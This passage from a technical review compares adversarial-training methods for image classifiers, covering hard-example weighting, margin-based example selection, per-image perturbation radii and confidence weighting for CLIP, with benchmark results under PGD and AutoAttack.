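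Hard images may be more useful before then. Liu and colleagues started with the easiest images and added progressively harder ones, which improved robustness only with early stopping. The results on large networks also fit this. Removing hard images from the start harmed WRN-34-10 in Dong and colleagues' experiments, while removing them from epoch 90 helped WRN-28-10 in Lee and colleagues' experiments. But these experiments also differed in their difficulty scores and training radius.

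Timing mattered less for label smoothing. Lee and colleagues took scores from a 90-epoch run and applied them in a new run. Accuracy under A³ was 53.69% when they applied the scores from the start, compared with 54.03% when they began at epoch 90. A direct test of timing would give hard images extra weight early in training and reduced weight later.

### The choice of test attack

Whether hard images appear useful also depends on the attack used for testing, and tests with PGD alone would suggest that they deserve more weight. Removing the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.3 points but raised it under A³ by 0.8. Dong and colleagues found that training on all the images, rather than removing 20%, gave about two points more accuracy under PGD, even with 1,000 steps, but no clear advantage under Square Attack or RayS and possibly a small disadvantage under AutoAttack.

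To find out why, Dong and colleagues started with 10,000 easy images and added 500 hard ones from a single class. Adding hard airplanes or ships alone only slightly widened the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack. Adding both widened it substantially, mostly for ships. Adding hard airplanes and horses together, or more easy airplanes and ships, had little effect.

Airplanes and ships can look alike against a plain blue background. Dong and colleagues suggest that when hard images from two such classes share features, the attack has trouble finding a direction that leads from one class to the other. The adversarial examples still exist, but PGD finds fewer of them. Extra weight on hard images would strengthen this effect, which could explain why GAIRAT gained 7.4 points under PGD-10 in their tests but lost 15.8 under AutoAttack.

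## Using the same scores to choose examples and set perturbation sizes

Besides weighting the loss, a training program can use clean confidence and margins to choose which images to attack, how far it may alter them, and in which direction. Some of these methods treat hard images in the opposite way from MART and MAIL. Setting the perturbation size by margin has improved accuracy under AutoAttack more reliably than weighting the loss.

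### Attacking only images near the boundary

Most of the cost of adversarial training comes from the attacks, so attacking fewer images saves time. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack only a quarter of each batch. They draw these images at random, with probabilities proportional to

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{|m(x)| + c},$$

where $m$ is the logit margin of the clean image and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The network then minimizes the average adversarial loss on the chosen images plus a clean loss on the whole batch. All images have an equal chance of selection in the first two epochs, when margins are still unreliable.

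Because the rule uses the absolute value of the margin, an image with a margin of −4 is as unlikely to be chosen as one with a margin of 4. The rule therefore mostly skips confidently misclassified images, which MART and MAIL weight most heavily. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* found that removing such images helped. Skipping them is milder, because they still contribute to the clean loss, but it is also risky, since leaving misclassified images unperturbed sharply reduced robustness in MART's subset experiment.

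On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, margin-based selection reached 40.25% accuracy under PGD-40, compared with 38.02% for full PGD training, which attacks every image, and 30.23% for attacking a random quarter. Its accuracy on clean images was also slightly higher than with full PGD training (79.32% against 78.73%). Training took 199 minutes instead of 256, a 22% reduction, although the paper describes it as nearly twofold.

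These results are weak evidence of robustness. The paper lists AutoAttack among its tests but reports results only for PGD-40. A network trained only on clean images kept 11.55% accuracy under PGD-40, whereas PGD normally reduces the accuracy of such networks to about zero. The full PGD baseline is also more than ten points below most ResNet-18 results in other papers.

### A retest, and a score based on stability

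*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* retested the margin rule in 2026 and proposed an alternative, AGAT. The CIFAR-10 results below are averages of three runs, and each selective method uses 20% of the batch. IDS, a 2022 method, attacks every image but updates the network only on the clean and adversarial examples with the highest losses.

| Method | Natural | PGD-50 | Training time |
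|---|---|---|---|
| Attack every image | 73.87% | 36.09% | 19 minutes |
| Random selection | 71.44% | 31.95% | not reported |
| Margin-based selection | 73.56% | 31.92% | 100 minutes |
| IDS | 44.66% | 29.52% | 24 minutes |
| AGAT | 74.40% | 38.49% | 16 minutes |

Training with margin-based selection produced models no more robust than training with random selection, and it took five times as long as attacking every image. Computing the margins takes only one extra run of the network per batch, so the slowdown probably comes from the implementation. Margin-based selection beat random selection by 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 but trailed it by 2.9 on Tiny ImageNet, and its models were less robust than those from full PGD training on both datasets.

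The paper also proves that a large margin does not guarantee stability. Its example is a two-class classifier with one logit fixed at zero. The other logit is $A$ at the clean image and falls linearly by $n$ per unit of distance. The margin at the clean image is therefore $A$, and the decision boundary is $A/n$ away. With $A = 5$, that distance is 5 if $n = 1$ but 0.005 if $n = 1{,}000$. The proof shows that such classifiers exist, not that trained networks often behave this way.

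AGAT is meant to measure the network's rate of change directly. It flips, shifts or partly erases each image, divides the resulting change in the logits by the change in the pixels, and attacks the images with the highest ratios. A second theorem shows that this ratio never exceeds the network's maximum rate of change within a neighbourhood that contains both versions of the image. But a flipped photograph is usually far outside the 8/255 ball, so the ratio may be a poor measure of stability inside it. AGAT's lead over full PGD training still needs to be tested with AutoAttack.

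### Larger perturbations for easy images

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, leave the loss weights equal and give each image its own radius:

$$\epsilon_i = e^{\alpha\,\mathrm{PM}(x_i)} \cdot \frac{8}{255}.$$

The paper calls this the margin-weighted perturbation budget (MWPB). An image exactly on the decision boundary gets the usual radius, an easy image gets a larger one, and a misclassified image gets a smaller one. The paper calls its score a logit margin but defines it with probabilities. The reported radii, from about 4.6/255 to 14.1/255 at $\alpha = 0.58$, also suggest probabilities, because they fit a score between −1 and 1.

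They reason that an attack raises the loss by roughly the radius times the size of the loss gradient, so easy images, which have smaller gradients, need larger perturbations to become useful training examples. The proof assumes that a higher loss always means a larger gradient with respect to the pixels. This isn't true in general, because the logits can change at different rates around different images.

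The experiments are more convincing than the proof. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, these were the results:

| Method | What the score controls | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Nothing | 56.12% | 51.92% |
| GAIRAT | Loss weight | 60.76% | 42.29% |
| MAIL | Loss weight | 60.49% | 47.11% |
| MWPB | Radius | 59.18% | 54.16% |

MWPB raised accuracy slightly less than the weighting schemes did under PGD, but it kept most of its gain under AutoAttack. VIR-AT's loss weights, from an overlapping group of researchers, added almost nothing under AutoAttack on the same architecture. MWPB also raised accuracy by two points under SPSA and one point under Square. When Fakorede and colleagues added MWPB to standard training, TRADES and MART on CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack accuracy rose by 1.3 to 4.9 points.

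Two other changes complicate the comparison. The first 80 of 110 epochs use a radius of only 4/255 for every image, and most images have positive margins, so the average radius in the remaining epochs is probably well above 8/255. A sweep of $\alpha$ helps to separate these effects:

| $\alpha$ | Possible radii, in units of 1/255 | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.2 to 8.8 | 88.93% | 56.25% | 51.67% |
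| 0.3 | 5.9 to 10.8 | 88.29% | 57.80% | 52.58% |
| 0.58 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 86.82% | 59.18% | 54.16% |
| 0.85 | 3.4 to 18.7 | 85.11% | 59.39% | 54.02% |
| 1.2 | 2.4 to 26.6 | 83.75% | 59.69% | 53.50% |

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the radii are nearly equal, so this row mainly shows the effect of the gentle start. Natural accuracy is 2.7 points higher than with standard training, and robustness is about the same. Increasing $\alpha$ to 0.58 lowers natural accuracy by 2.1 points and raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.5 points. A larger radius for every image might have a similar effect, but the paper doesn't test this.

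The gain seems to come from larger perturbations of easy images rather than smaller perturbations of hard ones. A second version of the method, which uses the spread of the predicted probabilities around that of the true class, never sets a radius below 8/255. It still reached 54.08% under AutoAttack, almost the same as MWPB.

Setting a separate radius for each image doesn't always prevent misleading PGD results. MMA, a 2019 method, searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify each image. In the same tests, its accuracy was 57.12% under PGD-20 but 44.52% under AutoAttack.

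### Radii in fast adversarial training

More direct evidence for gentler attacks on hard images comes from single-step training. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked each batch of 128 images by the probability of the true class. Halving the perturbation radius for only the four least confident images raised natural accuracy by 1.1 points and accuracy under PGD and CW attacks by about 0.4 points each. Raising the radius to 12/255 for low-confidence images could cause catastrophic overfitting, while raising it to 16/255 for high-confidence images did not.

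The DDG method sets each image's perturbation radius between 4/255 and 12/255 according to its confidence rank. With the published settings, only about eight images at each end of the ranking get a radius much different from 8/255. DDG also changes the labels of images that the network misclassifies under attack and adds a smoothness penalty.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, DDG reached 60.44% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 56.36% for TDAT, the earlier method it builds on. Under AutoAttack, the two were nearly equal, at 48.08% and 48.06%. In the ablation, the radius rule improved the best checkpoint's accuracy by 1.0 point on natural examples, 0.9 points under PGD-10 and 0.3 points under CW. At the last checkpoint, it added nothing under PGD-10.

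### Changing the direction of the attack

*A3T* keeps the usual radius but attacks the predicted label instead of the true one. For a correctly classified image the two labels are the same, so the attack doesn't change. For a misclassified image, ordinary PGD moves the input further into the wrong class, whereas A3T pushes it out of that class, usually towards the boundary. The network still trains on the perturbed image with the true label.

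Suppose a classifier chooses the positive class when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, and misclassifies a positive example at (0.3, 0.4). With a radius of 0.1, ordinary PGD moves the example further from the boundary, to (0.2, 0.3), while A3T moves it closer, to (0.4, 0.5). The paper proves for linear two-class models that A3T's example is never further from the boundary than PGD's. But with ten classes, moving an image away from the wrong class doesn't always bring it closer to the right one.

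On CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, A3T reached 88.98% natural accuracy and 52.07% accuracy under AutoAttack. The early-stopped model of Rice and colleagues is a fairer baseline than the original PGD model, which the paper uses. A3T's natural accuracy is 3.6 points higher than the early-stopped model's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.4 points lower. A3T doesn't prevent robust overfitting, since its accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 54.59% at the best checkpoint to 52.39% at the last.

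### A penalty instead of a fixed radius

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, let the attack set its own perturbation size. For a perturbation $\delta$, it maximizes

$$\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) - \lambda \|\delta\|_2,$$

where $\ell$ is the CW margin loss. The attack takes five steps, with a growing penalty $\lambda$ and a shrinking step size, and uses the same schedule for every image. In practice, it makes large changes to confidently classified images and almost none to confidently misclassified ones.

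The aim was robustness to attacks not used in training, such as colour shifts, spatial distortions and blurring. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, average accuracy on these attacks was 55.4%, compared with 40.8% for L-infinity PGD training. Accuracy under L-infinity PGD attacks was lower, at 48.1% compared with 53.4%.

An ablation combined the confidence-based perturbation sizes with ordinary PGD training, without the penalty. Images with clean confidence below 0.1 were perturbed within only 3% of the full radius. This share increased with confidence, reaching the full radius above 0.5. Accuracy on the unfamiliar attacks rose to 44.5%, while accuracy under L-infinity PGD fell to 51.5%. Confidence-based radii thus account for only part of the penalty method's gain. The drop in PGD accuracy agrees with the evidence from MWPB that shrinking the radius for hard images is not what improves robustness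 at 8/255.

### One image, three treatments

The following invented example applies three methods to three images from a three-class problem. The network misclassifies the hard image with high confidence. The selection chances assume the program draws one of the three images, and the radii use $\alpha = 0.58$.

| | Easy | Uncertain | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prediction, true class first | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 |
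| Probability margin | 0.85 | 0.10 | −0.97 |
| Logit margin | 2.89 | 0.22 | −4.58 |
| MART's weight on the KL term | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Chance of selection for attack | 7% | 89% | 4% |
| MWPB radius | 13.1/255 | 8.5/255 | 4.6/255 |

MART gives the hard image ten times the weight of the easy one. Margin-based selection rarely attacks either image, but attacks the easy one slightly more often. MWPB attacks both and allows the easy image almost three times the perturbation. If the hard image has a wrong label, MART gives the most weight to a labelling error, while the other two methods limit its effect on training. If the hard image is an ordinary one that the network has not learned yet, margin-based selection and MWPB may give it too little adversarial training.

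### Confidence weights in large pretrained models

Naghavian and Tavassolipour (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting*, applied a weight much like MART's to CLIP. This model learned to match images with text, so it can sort images into classes it was never trained on by comparing them with the class names. Their method, CAW, fine-tunes the image encoder on Tiny ImageNet with two-step PGD and a radius of 1/255. It adds this term to the adversarial cross-entropy, along with a penalty that keeps the image features close to those of the original model:

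$$\big(1 - p_y(x')\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p^{\text{orig}}(x)\big).$$

Unlike MART, CAW takes its confidence from the adversarial image and its clean prediction from a frozen copy of the original CLIP. The frozen copy helps preserve what CLIP has already learned, but its mistakes are never corrected during training. CLIP classifies only 57% of clean Tiny ImageNet test images correctly, so for many training images the KL term probably pulls the model's prediction towards a wrong class throughout training.

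Across 15 datasets, CAW averaged 33.51% under AutoAttack, against 31.63% for TGA-ZSR, the next best method. Its average under PGD-100 was only 1.4 points higher than under AutoAttack, so it shows no sign of the large gap between the two attacks seen with GAIRAT. CAW led PMG-AFT, another fine-tuning method, by 1.7 points under PGD-100 at a radius of 1/255. Its lead averaged over radii of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 was only 0.3 points, which implies that it was behind on average at the two larger radii.

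Adding the weighted KL term to cross-entropy raised average accuracy under PGD-100 from 30.4% to 33.6%, and clean accuracy from 45.6% to 51.5%. The ablation has no version with equal weights, so the whole gain could come from matching the original model's predictions rather than from the weighting.

Confidence can also weight predictions at test time. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) combines three branches of a model using the score $m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$, where $m$ is a branch's highest predicted probability, so the most confident branch counts most.

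*A3T* tested its change of attack direction on the language model DeBERTa, perturbing the model's internal representation of the text instead of the words. Average accuracy on six language-understanding tasks was 88.4% without an attack and 51.9% under attack, compared with 84.4% and 49.1% for ordinary adversarial training. About four-fifths of the gain without an attack came from one task, MRPC, where the goal is to detect whether two sentences have the same meaning. Under attack, accuracy rose by 5 to 11 points on three tasks and fell slightly on the other three.
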